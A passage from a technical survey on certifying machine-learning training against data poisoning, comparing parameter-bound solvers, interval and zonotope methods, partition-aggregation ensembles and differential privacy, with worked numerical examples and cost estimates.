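Sosnin and colleagues hope to tighten their bounds with more expressive sets, but the number of symbols these sets require is a serious obstacle. With 10,000 uncertain weights, an interval method stores two numbers for each activation, while a zonotope may need 10,000 coefficients, plus one for every ReLU of uncertain sign. A polynomial zonotope that kept every product of two weight symbols could need 50 million coefficients.

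## Bounding each parameter separately

An interval method computes all the bounds of a parameter box in one pass through the network, but a solver needs a separate run for each. For a model with m parameters, *MIBP-Cert* therefore solves 2m problems per update:

minimize θⱼ′ and maximize θⱼ′, for j = 1, …, m.

All 2m problems have the same constraints, so Lorenz and colleagues build the constraints once per update and change only the objective. No problem needs the result of another, so 2m machines could solve them at the same time. The experiments gave each task up to 32 processor cores, and the paper lists a parallel implementation among possible improvements.

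Bounding each parameter separately hardly makes the problems smaller, unlike splitting by iteration or by layer. To find the largest value of one weight in the first layer, the solver still needs the forward pass of every example in the batch and the backward pass down to that layer. For a weight in the last layer, it can skip the backward pass through the layers below, but it still needs the full forward pass.

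### Exact bounds and a loose box

Splitting the objective does not loosen any individual bound, because the largest possible value of θ₁ is the same whether or not the certifier also bounds θ₂. The certifier loses precision when it combines the 2m bounds into a box, which allows every parameter to take its extreme value at the same time.

In the half-moons experiment by Sosnin and colleagues, for each of the 20 bounds on the ten parameters, some label flip puts the parameter exactly at the bound, so no method could tighten any of them. The whole gap between the certified region and the region where all the retrained models agree must therefore come from combining the bounds into a box.

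The model's score for a point x shows where the gap comes from. It is a sum of ten products,

score(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ₁₀φ₁₀(x),

where the φⱼ(x) are the ten cubic features of the point. The lowest score over the box takes each θⱼ at whichever end of its interval lowers the sum. In real training, one label flip determines all ten parameters at once, and that flip would have to attain ten separate bounds to produce the same score.

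How much bounding each parameter separately loosens the bound on the score depends on the shape of the reachable parameter set. If the set were a ball of radius r, the score could deviate from its central value by up to r times the Euclidean length of the feature vector. The box around the ball allows a deviation of r times the sum of the features' absolute values, which can be √m times as large for m parameters, or about 3 times for ten parameters and 100 times for 10,000. For a thin set, the factor has no limit. For example, a box allows θ₁ + θ₂ to vary even if every reachable setting satisfies θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.

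Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of keeping such relations in linear regression by comparing their zonotope method with an interval method by Meyer and colleagues. The two tasks were predicting the fuel consumption of cars and the cost of medical insurance, both with uncertain training labels. A prediction counted as robust if its possible range was narrower than 5% of the label range for cars, or 0.8% for insurance. When the labels were very uncertain, the interval method failed to certify most test predictions, while the zonotope method certified all of them. The interval method also ignores relations between the weights and the labels, so the parameter box probably accounts for only part of the difference.

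### How the solving time grows

Lorenz and colleagues timed one epoch of *MIBP-Cert*, a single update, on Two-Moons with ε = 0.01. They first widened a small network and then deepened it. The last two columns are calculated from their numbers.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Parameters | Time | Problems | Average per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 5 | 27 | 0.75 s | 54 | 14 ms |
| 1 × 10 | 52 | 1.24 s | 104 | 12 ms |
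| 1 × 20 | 102 | 4.79 s | 204 | 23 ms |
| 1 × 30 | 152 | 27.7 s | 304 | 91 ms |
| 2 × 5 | 57 | 2.37 s | 114 | 21 ms |
| 3 × 5 | 87 | 6.24 s | 174 | 36 ms |
| 4 × 5 | 117 | 12.9 s | 234 | 55 ms |
| 5 × 5 | 147 | 22.1 s | 294 | 75 ms |

Overall, training time grew with roughly the square of the parameter count, because a larger network means more problems and each one is harder. The paper concludes that training time "corresponds roughly to the number of parameters", which understates this growth. The widest network has 5.6 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 37 times as long. The deepest has 5.4 times as many and took 29 times as long. The last step of widening increased the parameter count by half, and the update took almost six times as long.

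Even these times are optimistic, because they are for the first update, which starts from known parameters. For the network with 102 parameters, the average time over the first five epochs was 19 seconds, four times the figure in the table, even though ε was a hundred times smaller.

The difficulty of each problem depends mainly on how much the solver has to branch. Lorenz and colleagues put the number of yes/no decisions per update at roughly (n + k)·b for a network with n activations and k classes that trains on b examples at a time. With 20 hidden neurons, two classes and 100 examples, that makes 2,200. They also counted the branches that the solver explored during the first two updates:

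| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Batch size 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

Lorenz and colleagues point out that these counts are far below the theoretical worst case, which is exponential. But with batches of 100, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplied the number of branches by 1,500. If the counts cover all 408 problems that two updates of the standard network require, the solver finished most of them without branching at ε = 0.01 and explored an average of more than 400 branches per problem at ε = 0.1. The number grows because most ReLUs are certainly active or certainly inactive under small perturbations, while larger ones leave more of them for the solver to decide.

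A language model with 7 billion parameters would need 14 billion solves for every update. At 14 milliseconds each, the average for the network with 27 parameters, one machine would take about six years per update and 10,000 machines about five hours. The actual time would be far longer, because each problem would contain 7 billion uncertain weights and the passes through the whole network. More machines could solve more problems at once, but each problem would stay the same size. An interval method also computes 14 billion bounds, but it gets them all from one pass, and they take up 56 gigabytes at four bytes each.

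A certifier can start from the interval bounds and use the solver to tighten only some of them. The result is still a valid box, because each bound is valid by itself. Lorenz and colleagues suggest selectively combining their bounds with faster approximations in this way, but they have not tested it.

### Adding directions

The solver can maximize any weighted sum of the parameters, so the certifier is free to choose other objectives. Sosnin and colleagues describe an enclosure of the form

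Θ = { θ : Aθ ≤ c },

where each row of A is a direction and the solver computes the matching entry of c by maximizing the parameters in that direction. The result is a polytope. A box is the special case with 2m directions, two for each parameter. The experiments in *Abstract Gradient Training* use only boxes.

Bounding one well-chosen direction as well can be enough to make a proof succeed. In the earlier example with two reachable settings, (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also contains (1, 1), so it can't be used to prove that the parameters add up to less than 1.5. If the solver also maximizes θ₁ + θ₂, it finds that the sum is at most 1, which proves the claim.

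For a linear model, the best direction for a test point is its own feature vector, because the score is the sum of the parameters weighted by those features. On half-moons, minimizing or maximizing the score with one more solve per test point would close the gap. The exact method in the 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues also optimizes test predictions directly, for all test points at once. In a network with hidden layers, the output is not a weighted sum of the parameters, so no single direction determines a prediction. The certifier can still optimize the test prediction directly in the last sub-problem. The choice of directions matters in the earlier sub-problems, which have to pass on a set of parameters.

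Covering all directions is infeasible. Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* that accurate polytopes are feasible only in low dimensions, because the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Even adding just the sum and difference of every pair of parameters raises the total to 2m² problems, or 20,808 instead of 204 for the network with 102 parameters.

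### Bounding parameters in blocks

Dividing the parameters into small blocks and keeping only the relations within each block takes less computation. Bogomolov and colleagues do this for linear systems in engineering, with two variables per block. In two dimensions, the number of directions needed grows only with 1/√ε, where ε is now the relative error of the polygon. If a regular polygon is drawn around a disk, its corners extend past the disk by about 5% of the radius with ten sides and about 1% with 20. Bogomolov and colleagues applied the method to a system with more than 10,000 variables, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier approaches could handle.

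For a training update, a certifier could pair up the parameters and bound the sum and difference of each pair as well as the two parameters themselves. That makes eight problems per pair, or 4m in total, which is only twice as many as for a box.

The three-parameter example, in which the ordinary box grows by a factor of 1.1 per update although every run converges, shows what a block can achieve. Let the certifier bound θ₁ and θ₂ jointly, through their sum and their difference, and θ₃ alone. Let s be the largest possible size of θ₁ + θ₂, and t the largest possible size of θ₃. Leaving out the data terms, one update gives

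s′ = 0.2s + 0.6t and t′ = 0.3s + 0.5t,

while the bound on θ₁ − θ₂ shrinks by a factor of 0.8. If all three parameters start between −1 and 1, then s = 2 and t = 1. The bound on θ₃ rises to 1.1 after the first update, then falls to 0.85 and 0.68, and from there on shrinks by about 20% per update. These are the same values that the solver finds when it bounds all the updates in one window. The certifier gets them by bounding one update at a time, with six problems per update, as many as for the ordinary box.

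A result this good is not guaranteed in larger models, because the relations between blocks are still missing. Bogomolov and colleagues avoid repeated losses by applying powers of the full system matrix to the initial set, so errors do not build up from step to step when the inputs are constant. Neural network training has no fixed matrix whose powers a certifier could use this way.

### Rotating the box

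A rotated box also needs 2m problems, but its sides follow m chosen directions in place of the parameter axes. In the three-parameter example, the eigenvectors of the update matrix suggest the following coordinates:

q₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃, q₂ = θ₁ − θ₂, q₃ = θ₁ + θ₂ − 2θ₃.

Without the data terms, the update multiplies q₁ by −0.1 and both q₂ and q₃ by 0.8. Each coordinate depends only on its own previous value, so every side of the box shrinks to at most 0.8 of its length with each update. With the data terms, the three sides settle at widths of 0.07, 0.2 and 0.4. Converted back to θ, these widths allow θ₁ and θ₂ to vary by at most 0.19 and θ₃ by at most 0.16. The true width is 0.13.

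*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that read long sequences. If the matrix of a linear step is known and is either diagonal or has no negative entries, drawing a box after every step gives the same result as computing the exact reachable set and drawing one box around it at the end. For a quadratic loss, the update matrix of gradient descent is symmetric, so using its eigenvectors as coordinates always makes it diagonal.

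With momentum, where each update also continues part of the previous one, the parameters can spiral towards the optimum, and no choice of real-valued axes makes such an update diagonal. In a two-dimensional example from Xie and Alanwar, every step rotates the parameters and shrinks distances by 15%, but the box bounding the parameters eventually grows by 20% per step. Disks avoid this growth because a rotated disk is still a disk, and for a fixed rotation they overestimate the radius by at most a factor of π/2.

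Zhu and colleagues use a rotated box in the simplification step that makes their zonotopes converge for ridge regression. They transform the part of the zonotope that no longer shares symbols with the data, enclose it in a box, and transform the box back. In the new coordinates, the enclosure is stable if an update leaves the box's edge lengths unchanged, which gives one linear equation per parameter. A common way to choose the axes is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set extends furthest.

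Rotating the box is harder for neural networks because the curvature of the loss changes during training and depends on the uncertain parameters and data. Axes that fit one update may not fit the next, and each change of axes requires a new enclosure. Storing a full set of axes for m parameters also takes m² entries, which is 100 million for 10,000 parameters and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for 7 billion. Interval propagation needs a separate range for each weight, so it would have to convert the rotated box back into an ordinary one before every forward pass. A solver can use the rotated box directly, as a set of linear constraints.

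### Certifying only some of the parameters

The number of problems also falls if training changes only part of the model. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model is frozen except for a final layer with 4,096 inputs and two outputs. This layer has 8,194 parameters including biases, so an update takes 16,388 solves, down from 14 billion. If the features of the training examples are certain, the certifier can compute the outputs of the frozen layers once and use them as fixed inputs to a linear model. If the features may change, it has to bound those outputs, which it can do with methods for verifying trained networks because the frozen weights are constants.

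Let φ be the frozen parameters and ψ the trained ones. The certificate keeps φ at a single value and encloses only ψ. This is sound if

every dataset D′ in T(D) leads to the same φ.

A certifier may treat the parameters φ as constant only if the real training run also keeps them frozen. Otherwise the reachable parameter set contains models with other values of φ that the enclosing set leaves out, so a certifier may not hold a trained layer constant just to save time.

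Sosnin and colleagues give a valid case. Before training a classifier on MNIST digits, they use PCA to reduce each image to 32 features. This projection acts as a frozen first layer. It is computed from the training images, but the certificate covers only label flips and PCA does not use labels, so every allowed dataset gives the same projection. Freezing the pre-trained layers in their fine-tuning experiments is also sound, because the examples that may change were not used to train those layers.

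The same projection would be invalid in a certificate against the removal of training images. Deleting an image changes the average image and the directions of greatest variation, so retraining without it would give every remaining image slightly different features. A certificate that kept the original projection would describe a model that still depends on the deleted image. To fix this, the operator could compute the projection from a separate set of images that nobody can ask to have removed, or the certifier could account for changes in the projection when computing its bounds.

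## Bounding each training example separately

A sub-problem for a single parameter still contains every example in the batch. A certifier can remove the other examples too by bounding each example's gradient alone and then combining the results. The SGD update allows this because it averages over examples:

θ′ = θ − (α / b) · (δ₁ + … + δ_b),

where b is the batch size and δᵢ is the gradient of example i. The terms are not fully independent. All the gradients come from the same parameters θ, and at most n of the examples may change. Abstract Gradient Training ignores the shared parameters and accounts for the budget n when it combines the gradients.

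### The cost of ignoring the shared parameters

Bounding each example's gradient separately can give a loose bound on the average gradient. Suppose a linear model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, each between −1 and 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the batch contains two examples with label 0 and features (1, 1) and (1, −1). The gradients of their losses with respect to θ₁ are θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂. Each can be anything from −2 to 2, so bounding them separately only shows that the average is between −2 and 2. The average is actually θ₁, which is between −1 and 1. An average of 2 would require θ₂ to be 1 for the first example and −1 for the second, but both examples use the same weights.

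The data in this example is unchanged and both individual ranges are exact, so a better method for bounding single gradients would not help. Bounding each example separately can lose much more precision when there are more weights. With 100 weights and 100 uncorrelated features of ±1, a single gradient can reach 100 while the average never exceeds 1. Only the first update avoids this problem, because its starting parameters are known.

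### Rules for combining the gradients

The certifier first works through the network layer by layer to compute a lower bound δᵢ⁻ and an upper bound δᵢ⁺ on the gradient for each example and each parameter. These bounds hold for all θ in the current box. Sosnin and colleagues then give a rule for each perturbation model. The formulas below give the upper bound on the average gradient for one parameter, and the lower bounds are mirror images.

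If up to n examples may disappear from the batch, the average is highest when the n smallest gradients go:

upper bound = (sum of the b − n largest δᵢ⁺) / (b − n).

This also covers fewer than n removals, because dropping the smallest remaining gradient never lowers the average.

Suppose the batch has four examples with known gradients (4, 0), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (1, 1), and one of them may be removed. For the first parameter, the rule drops the second example, whose value is 0, and averages 4, 1 and 1 to get 2. For the second parameter, it drops the first example instead and also gets 2, so the combined upper bound is (2, 2).

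| Removed example | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (4, 0) | (0.67, 2) |
| (0, 4) | (2, 0.67) |
| One of the (1, 1) | (1.67, 1.67) |

No single removal reaches 2 in both coordinates. Each bound is exact on its own, but the certifier removes one example to compute the bound for the first parameter and a different example for the second. In a network with thousands of parameters, it may use thousands of different sets of n examples.

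Bounding an extra direction helps here, as it did for whole boxes. The examples' coordinates sum to 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the rule bounds the average sum at 10/3 ≈ 3.33. Removing one of the (1, 1) examples gives exactly this average, while the box allows a sum of 4.

Substitution needs the gradient clipping mentioned earlier. In the linear model above, the gradient for a weight is the prediction error times the feature, so an attacker who makes the features a thousand times larger can make the gradient a million times larger. If training clips every entry to the range from −κ to κ, the worst case removes the n smallest gradients and inserts n new ones of size κ:

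upper bound = (sum of the b − n largest clipped δᵢ⁺ + nκ) / b.

Clipping each gradient entry separately works well with interval bounds, because the certifier only has to clip the two endpoints of each interval. Differentially private training more often clips the norm of the whole gradient.

With κ = 4 and one substitution, the average gradient for the first parameter in the four-example batch lies between −0.5 and 2.5. With κ = 1, it lies between 0.25 and 1, an interval a quarter as wide. But κ = 1 also halves the average gradient on the original data, from 1.5 to 0.75, so the model learns differently even without an attack.

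The formula for substitution also covers only adding or only removing examples, as long as the other examples stay in their batches. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (2026) applies the framework to up to k additions, removals or substitutions, with entry-by-entry clipping.

Bounded changes need no clipping, because the perturbation model already limits the features and labels. The certifier bounds each gradient twice, once with the original data (δᵢ⁺) and once with every allowed change to that example (δ̃ᵢ⁺). It then gives the attacker the n largest increases:

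upper bound = (sum of all δᵢ⁺ + sum of the n largest differences δ̃ᵢ⁺ − δᵢ⁺) / b.

If the original upper bounds are 4, 0, 1 and 1 and the changed ones are 4.5, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, the largest increase is 2. With n = 1, the upper bound on the average rises from 1.5 to 2. Averaging all four changed bounds, ignoring the budget, would give 2.3.

Sosnin and colleagues compared the perturbation models for a logistic regression on a half-moons dataset with 3,000 examples. Removal gave the tightest bounds and substitution gave the loosest. The removal rule uses only gradients of examples already in the batch, while the other rules have to allow for unseen data.

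### One budget and many batches

These rules treat every batch as if all n changes fell into it. If 10,000 examples are split into ten batches of 1,000 and n = 5, the computation allows five changes in each batch, or 50 in one pass through the data. The bounds are therefore loose enough to cover datasets with 50 changes if each batch contains five of them. But a claim about the whole dataset is valid only for n = 5, because six changes might all fall in the same batch.

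Sosnin and colleagues point out that a weaker, probabilistic claim is possible if the attacker cannot control which batch a changed example enters. In the example, 50 changes placed at random average five per batch, and the chance that any batch receives more than 12 is below 1%. If the batches stay the same in every pass, a certificate with n = 12 per batch therefore covers 50 randomly placed changes with at least 99% probability.

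The gap closes when n equals the batch size, because then every example in the dataset may change. In the electricity experiments, Sosnin and colleagues still obtained useful error bounds for small bounded changes with n and the batch size both set to 10,000.

A certifier could also recover part of the lost budget by keeping n + 1 boxes, one for each number of changes already used. After an update, the box for two changes would have to enclose the cases where none, one or both were made in the current batch. This would limit the attacker to n changes per pass instead of n per batch. The count would have to restart with every pass, because the boxes do not record which examples changed. In the 14-update half-moons run with one label flip, the certifier would allow for seven flips instead of 14.

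*MIBP-Cert* has the same difficulty. Its constraints can limit the number of changed examples, but Lorenz and colleagues state that this works only when training uses the full dataset as a single batch, and they apply the same restriction to Abstract Gradient Training. This is probably because *MIBP-Cert* solves one update at a time. A constraint such as "at most five examples change" needs a yes/no variable for every example in the dataset, but the problem for one update contains only the variables for that update's batch, so the batch has to include the whole dataset.

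Small batches would still give sound certificates if each batch received the full budget, so the restriction appears to concern how precisely the method can enforce the limit. Even full batches do not enforce it exactly over the whole run, because the set of n changed examples can still differ from one update to the next.

### Giving each example to a solver

A solver, rather than interval arithmetic, could bound each training example's gradient. Sosnin and colleagues proposed this sample-wise decomposition in November 2025 for models where a whole batch is too large for one problem, but left it to future work. No test of it seems to have appeared since.

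In the *MIBP-Cert* experiments, each update of the network with 102 parameters and a batch of 100 required 204 problems with about 2,200 yes/no decisions each. Split by example, the same update would require 20,400 problems with about 22 decisions each. With a budget on bounded changes, the number of problems would double, because each example needs bounds with and without a change. All the problems could run at the same time.

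However, exact bounds on single gradients would still not capture the fact that the gradients depend on the same parameters. In the two-example model, a solver would return the same range as interval arithmetic for each gradient, −2 to 2. The certifier would then subtract the combined gradient from the old parameter, which can only widen the box.

Rewriting the update avoids the widening from the subtraction:

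θ′ = (1 / b) · [(θ − αδ₁) + … + (θ − αδ_b)].

Each term is the result of updating on one example alone. If the solver bounds these terms instead of the gradients, part of θ cancels within each problem. With α = 0.5 in the two-example model, bounding the gradients first puts the new θ₁ between −2 and 2, while bounding the terms puts it between −1 and 1. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, so half the width of the −1 to 1 range comes from letting θ₂ differ between the two examples.

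### Splitting the data among many models

Another family of methods changes the training so that each example can influence only a small part of the final classifier. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, a fixed rule assigns every training example to one of M groups, called shards. Each model trains on one shard, and the M models vote on each prediction. Adding or removing one example changes one shard and therefore at most one vote. The certificate needs no bounds on gradients or parameters, so it works for any deterministic training procedure.

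Suppose 50 models vote on an image, and "cat" gets 30 votes, "dog" 14 and other classes 6. The attacker does most damage by turning a vote for "cat" into one for "dog", which narrows the lead of 16 by two. After eight such changes the vote is 22 to 22. If ties go to "cat", the prediction is certified against eight changes. If ties go to "dog", it is certified against seven. In general, with v₁ votes for the winner and v₂ for the runner-up, the certified number is

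⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. The certifier uses the lowest value over all rival classes.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the old example leaves one shard and the new one may enter another. For label flips, a variant of DPA assigns examples to shards without looking at their labels, so a flip stays within one shard. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that this variant can also learn features from all the unlabelled data. The certificate remains valid because the attacker can change only labels.

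Even a unanimous vote of M models certifies at most M/2 changes, so certifying 500 label flips requires at least 1,000 models. With more models, each one trains on less data and is less accurate.

Two later methods improve the vote. Finite Aggregation cuts the data into more pieces and gives each piece to several models. It fixes the overlaps in advance, which limits the combinations of models an attacker can affect. Run-Off Election adds a second vote between the two leading classes, so models that preferred another class also help decide the result.

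Certificates become stronger when they cover many test images at once, because the attacker has to choose one set of shards for all of them. With separate certificates, the attacker can choose again for each image. *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a student thesis by Ooi at Imperial College London, gives an example with three models and three images, where the attacker controls one model. The attacker can change the result for any one image by corrupting the right model, so separate certificates cover none of the images. But corrupting a single model can't change all three results, so at least one stays correct.

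Ooi wrote the attacker's choice as a mixed-integer linear program and solved it for groups of test images. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50 shards and up to ten changes.

| Voting method | Images certified separately | Images certified in groups |
|---|---|---|
| DPA | 46.3% | 54.3% |
| Finite Aggregation | 48.2% | 52.9% |
| DPA with Run-Off Election | 49.0% | 56.2% |
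| Run-Off Election, 16 models per shard | 52.8% | 58.4% |

Finite Aggregation gained the least from grouping, probably because its overlapping models make the program harder to solve. Ooi had to use groups of 40 images for it, compared with 400 or 500 for the others. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends group certificates to text by treating the choice of each next token as a classification.

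### The comparison on MNIST

Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with DPA for label flips on the ten MNIST digits. For Abstract Gradient Training, they used the linear classifier on 32 PCA features and trained it for three updates, each on all 60,000 images, so the budget per batch equalled the budget for the dataset. The DPA results came from Levine and Feizi's paper, which used 3,000 models with 20 labelled images each.

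Computing the DPA guarantees took about 20 hours, at 0.4 minutes per model, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. DPA gave stronger guarantees at every number of label flips tested. Abstract Gradient Training could do better than randomized smoothing, a method for linear models that averages over random relabellings of the data, only when few labels were flipped.

The comparison reflects differences between the models as well as the certification methods, because each DPA model was larger than the linear classifier and trained under fewer restrictions. The 20-hour figure is for training the models one after another, but they could train in parallel. More machines would not reduce the total memory needed, since the operator has to store and run 3,000 models.

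The two certificates also prove different things. DPA certifies the vote of an ensemble built for this purpose, so it can't show whether an existing network would have learned something else from changed data.

### Certified models inside a vote

The vote-margin certificate assumes that one changed example can change a model's vote. If a certifier can prove that each model withstands some changes in its own shard, the attacker must change more examples per vote. In the vote of 30 to 14, the attacker needs to change nine votes when ties go to "cat". If every model provably withstands two label flips, changing each vote takes at least three, so the attack needs at least 27 flips. The certificate rises from eight flips to 26.

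When some models are easier to change than others, the attacker looks for the combination of votes that overturns the result with the least effort. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that a certifier can compute this minimum effort in polynomial time. The certifier only needs to find, for each rival class, the least effort required for that class to overtake the current winner. This is enough because, if a third class comes out ahead in the process, making that class win would have taken no more effort.

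Ooi combined voting with Abstract Gradient Training on the half-moons dataset. With 20 models and up to five changes, plain DPA certified 85% of the plane, and adding a certificate for each model raised the share to 99%.

But the two methods make opposite demands on the data. Voting benefits from many shards, while Abstract Gradient Training needs large batches. With a fixed total of 50,000 examples and up to 20 changes, Ooi found that splitting the data at first made the certificates worse:

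| Number of models | Share certified, 50,000 examples in total | Share certified, 10,000 examples per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4% | 75.3% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 88.8% |

With the total amount of training data fixed, certified accuracy exceeded that of a single model only with about 65 or more models. At that size, Abstract Gradient Training could certify the average model against only about one change, so most of the guarantee came from the vote. Adding models does help when each model keeps the same amount of data, as the right-hand column shows.

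Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied the same idea to CIFAR-10. They certified each model with a polynomial-time version of the neural tangent kernel, the formula for very wide networks. They considered Abstract Gradient Training too loose for their main experiments because its bounds become useless within a few updates, especially with many classes. In the median over the test images, ten shards with kernel certificates withstood up to 26.5% more label flips than 1,000 shards with the plain vote-margin certificate. This suggests that certified models can replace much of the splitting, but the kernel certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, they also use Abstract Gradient Training, which again requires large batches.

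## Guarantees that rest on one condition per update

A certifier can also split the run by iteration without a parameter box, by proving that every update satisfies one condition and using a theorem to extend the result to the whole run. Differential privacy, barrier certificates from control theory, and a recent method for models that learn from a stream of data all work this way. Their guarantees differ from the ones discussed so far, and most are less informative about any particular model.

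### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but it also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the data. It is a property of randomized training, so M(D) now stands for a random model. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of models,

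P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ.

Here ε measures the privacy loss, not the size of a change to the features, and δ is a very small probability. For example, S could be the set of models that classify a certain email as spam. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one training example can multiply the probability that training produces such a model by at most e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies each update in two ways. It shortens every example's gradient g to a length of at most C (Abstract Gradient Training clips each entry separately instead), and it adds random noise to the sum:

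θ′ = θ − (α / b) · (clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_b) + noise).

Removing an example shifts the sum of the clipped gradients by at most the clipping threshold C, whatever the parameters are. The certifier therefore doesn't need a box that bounds the parameters at the start of the update.

Suppose the model has one parameter, C = 1, and the noise x has a density proportional to e^(−|x|/100). A shift of 1 changes this density by a factor of at most e^0.01 at any point, so the update has a privacy loss of 0.01 with δ = 0. DP-SGD normally uses Gaussian noise, for which this factor has no upper limit far from the centre, and δ accounts for those rare outcomes.

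In the simplest composition theorem, the privacy losses of the updates add up. The probability of a sequence of parameters is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the parameters before it. If changing one example changes each step's probability by a factor of at most e^0.01, it changes the product over 100 steps by a factor of at most e^1 ≈ 2.7, so the total privacy loss of 100 updates is at most 1. If each update also has a δ, the δs add up too.

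An update whose batch does not contain the changed example has no loss. With ten fixed batches, 1,000 updates make 100 passes through the data, so the total loss is 1 instead of 10. Parameter boxes cannot use this, because they must allow the full budget in every batch.

Adding the privacy losses is pessimistic for long runs, because it assumes that every update reveals as much as possible. For 10,000 updates with a loss of 0.01 each, the sum is 100. The advanced composition theorem gives about 7.8 for the same run, but requires allowing a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Numerical methods can give an even smaller bound by tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss.

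### What n changed examples can do

The definition covers one changed example. For n changes, one can apply it n times, each time moving to a dataset that differs in one more example. This gives group privacy, which *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) states as follows. Training that is (ε, δ)-private for one change is, for n changes, private with

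ε′ = nε and δ′ = δ · (e^(nε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Suppose training on the original emails produces a model that answers "spam" with probability 99%, and δ = 0. After n changes, the probability of any other answer is at most 1% · e^(nε), and the probability of "spam" is at least 99% · e^(−nε). The table shows the better of the two resulting limits.

| Changed examples n | Lowest probability of "spam", ε = 0.1 | Lowest probability of "spam", ε = 2 |
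|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 0.0045% |
| 10 | 97.3% | 0.0000002% |
| 40 | 45.4% | practically zero |

"Spam" is guaranteed to remain the more likely answer for up to 39 changes when ε = 0.1, but for only one when ε = 2. Only the product nε matters, so a certificate for ten times as many changes requires an ε ten times smaller. Covering 600 changed labels, the number Sosnin and colleagues allowed per batch in the retinal-scan experiment, would require an ε below 0.0065.

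In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) apply the same argument to an attacker who wants to reduce some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a target. If δ = 0, reducing the quantity's expected value by a factor of τ takes at least (1/ε) · ln τ changes, so a tenfold reduction at ε = 0.1 takes at least 24. They assume that the attacker knows the data and the training algorithm but not the random noise values used in training. Their attacks on two private learning methods succeeded with enough changes but did less damage than the theory allows, so either the attacks were too weak or the bound is loose.

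Part of the looseness comes from summarizing the whole run in one pair (ε, δ). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the privacy profile instead, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. It also treats each combination of added and removed examples separately. For DP-SGD, the resulting certificates were stronger than earlier ones based on a coarser measure of privacy loss. Because privacy profiles of different random steps can be combined, the method also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 combine private training with noise on the test image.

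All of these certificates concern the probability of a result over the random noise, so a company with one trained spam filter cannot conclude that this filter would have given the same answer on other data. It can certify the most common answer of many filters, but only by training them all. If 1,000 independently trained models all answer "spam", the company can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the probability of that answer is at least 99.3%, and can use that figure in the group privacy bound. Sosnin and colleagues' certificates do not require training many models, because they hold with certainty for one given model.

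### Clipping layer by layer

DP-SGD needs the length of each example's whole gradient before it can clip, so it has to finish the backward pass first and then either store all the gradients or compute them again. Per-layer clipping avoids this by splitting the limit among the layers. With D layers, each layer's part of the gradient may have a length of at most C/√D. The whole gradient then has a length of at most

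√(D · C²/D) = C,

so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee. Training can clip each layer as soon as backpropagation reaches it. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, call this the most efficient and scalable style of clipping for distributed training.

Per-layer clipping makes training less precise, but the bound remains exact for the training that takes place. Suppose C = 1 and an example's gradient has length 0.9 in one layer and 0.1 in the other. Its total length is 0.91, so ordinary clipping would leave it unchanged. Per-layer clipping cuts the first part to 0.71 and leaves the second alone, which changes the gradient's direction. By contrast, splitting interval bounds by layer leaves training unchanged but loosens the bound.

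*Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) reports that fixed clipping limits for each layer tend to give worse models than ordinary clipping, while limits that adapt during training match or beat it. The paper also uses a related method that clips separately on each device to fine-tune the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with ε = 1. On a summarization task, the resulting model outperformed the largest GPT-2 fine-tuned without privacy. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, not the text GPT-3 was originally trained on.

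### The largest models trained this way

VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement describes it as the largest open model of this kind. It may still be, since Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) chose it a year later to study private pre-training in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

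Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report training *VaultGemma* for 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with batches of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The privacy guarantee for one sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 · 10⁻¹⁰. If the privacy losses simply added up, each update could have a loss of only 0.00002. The actual accounting is numerical and benefits from random batches. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence enters roughly one batch in 25,000.

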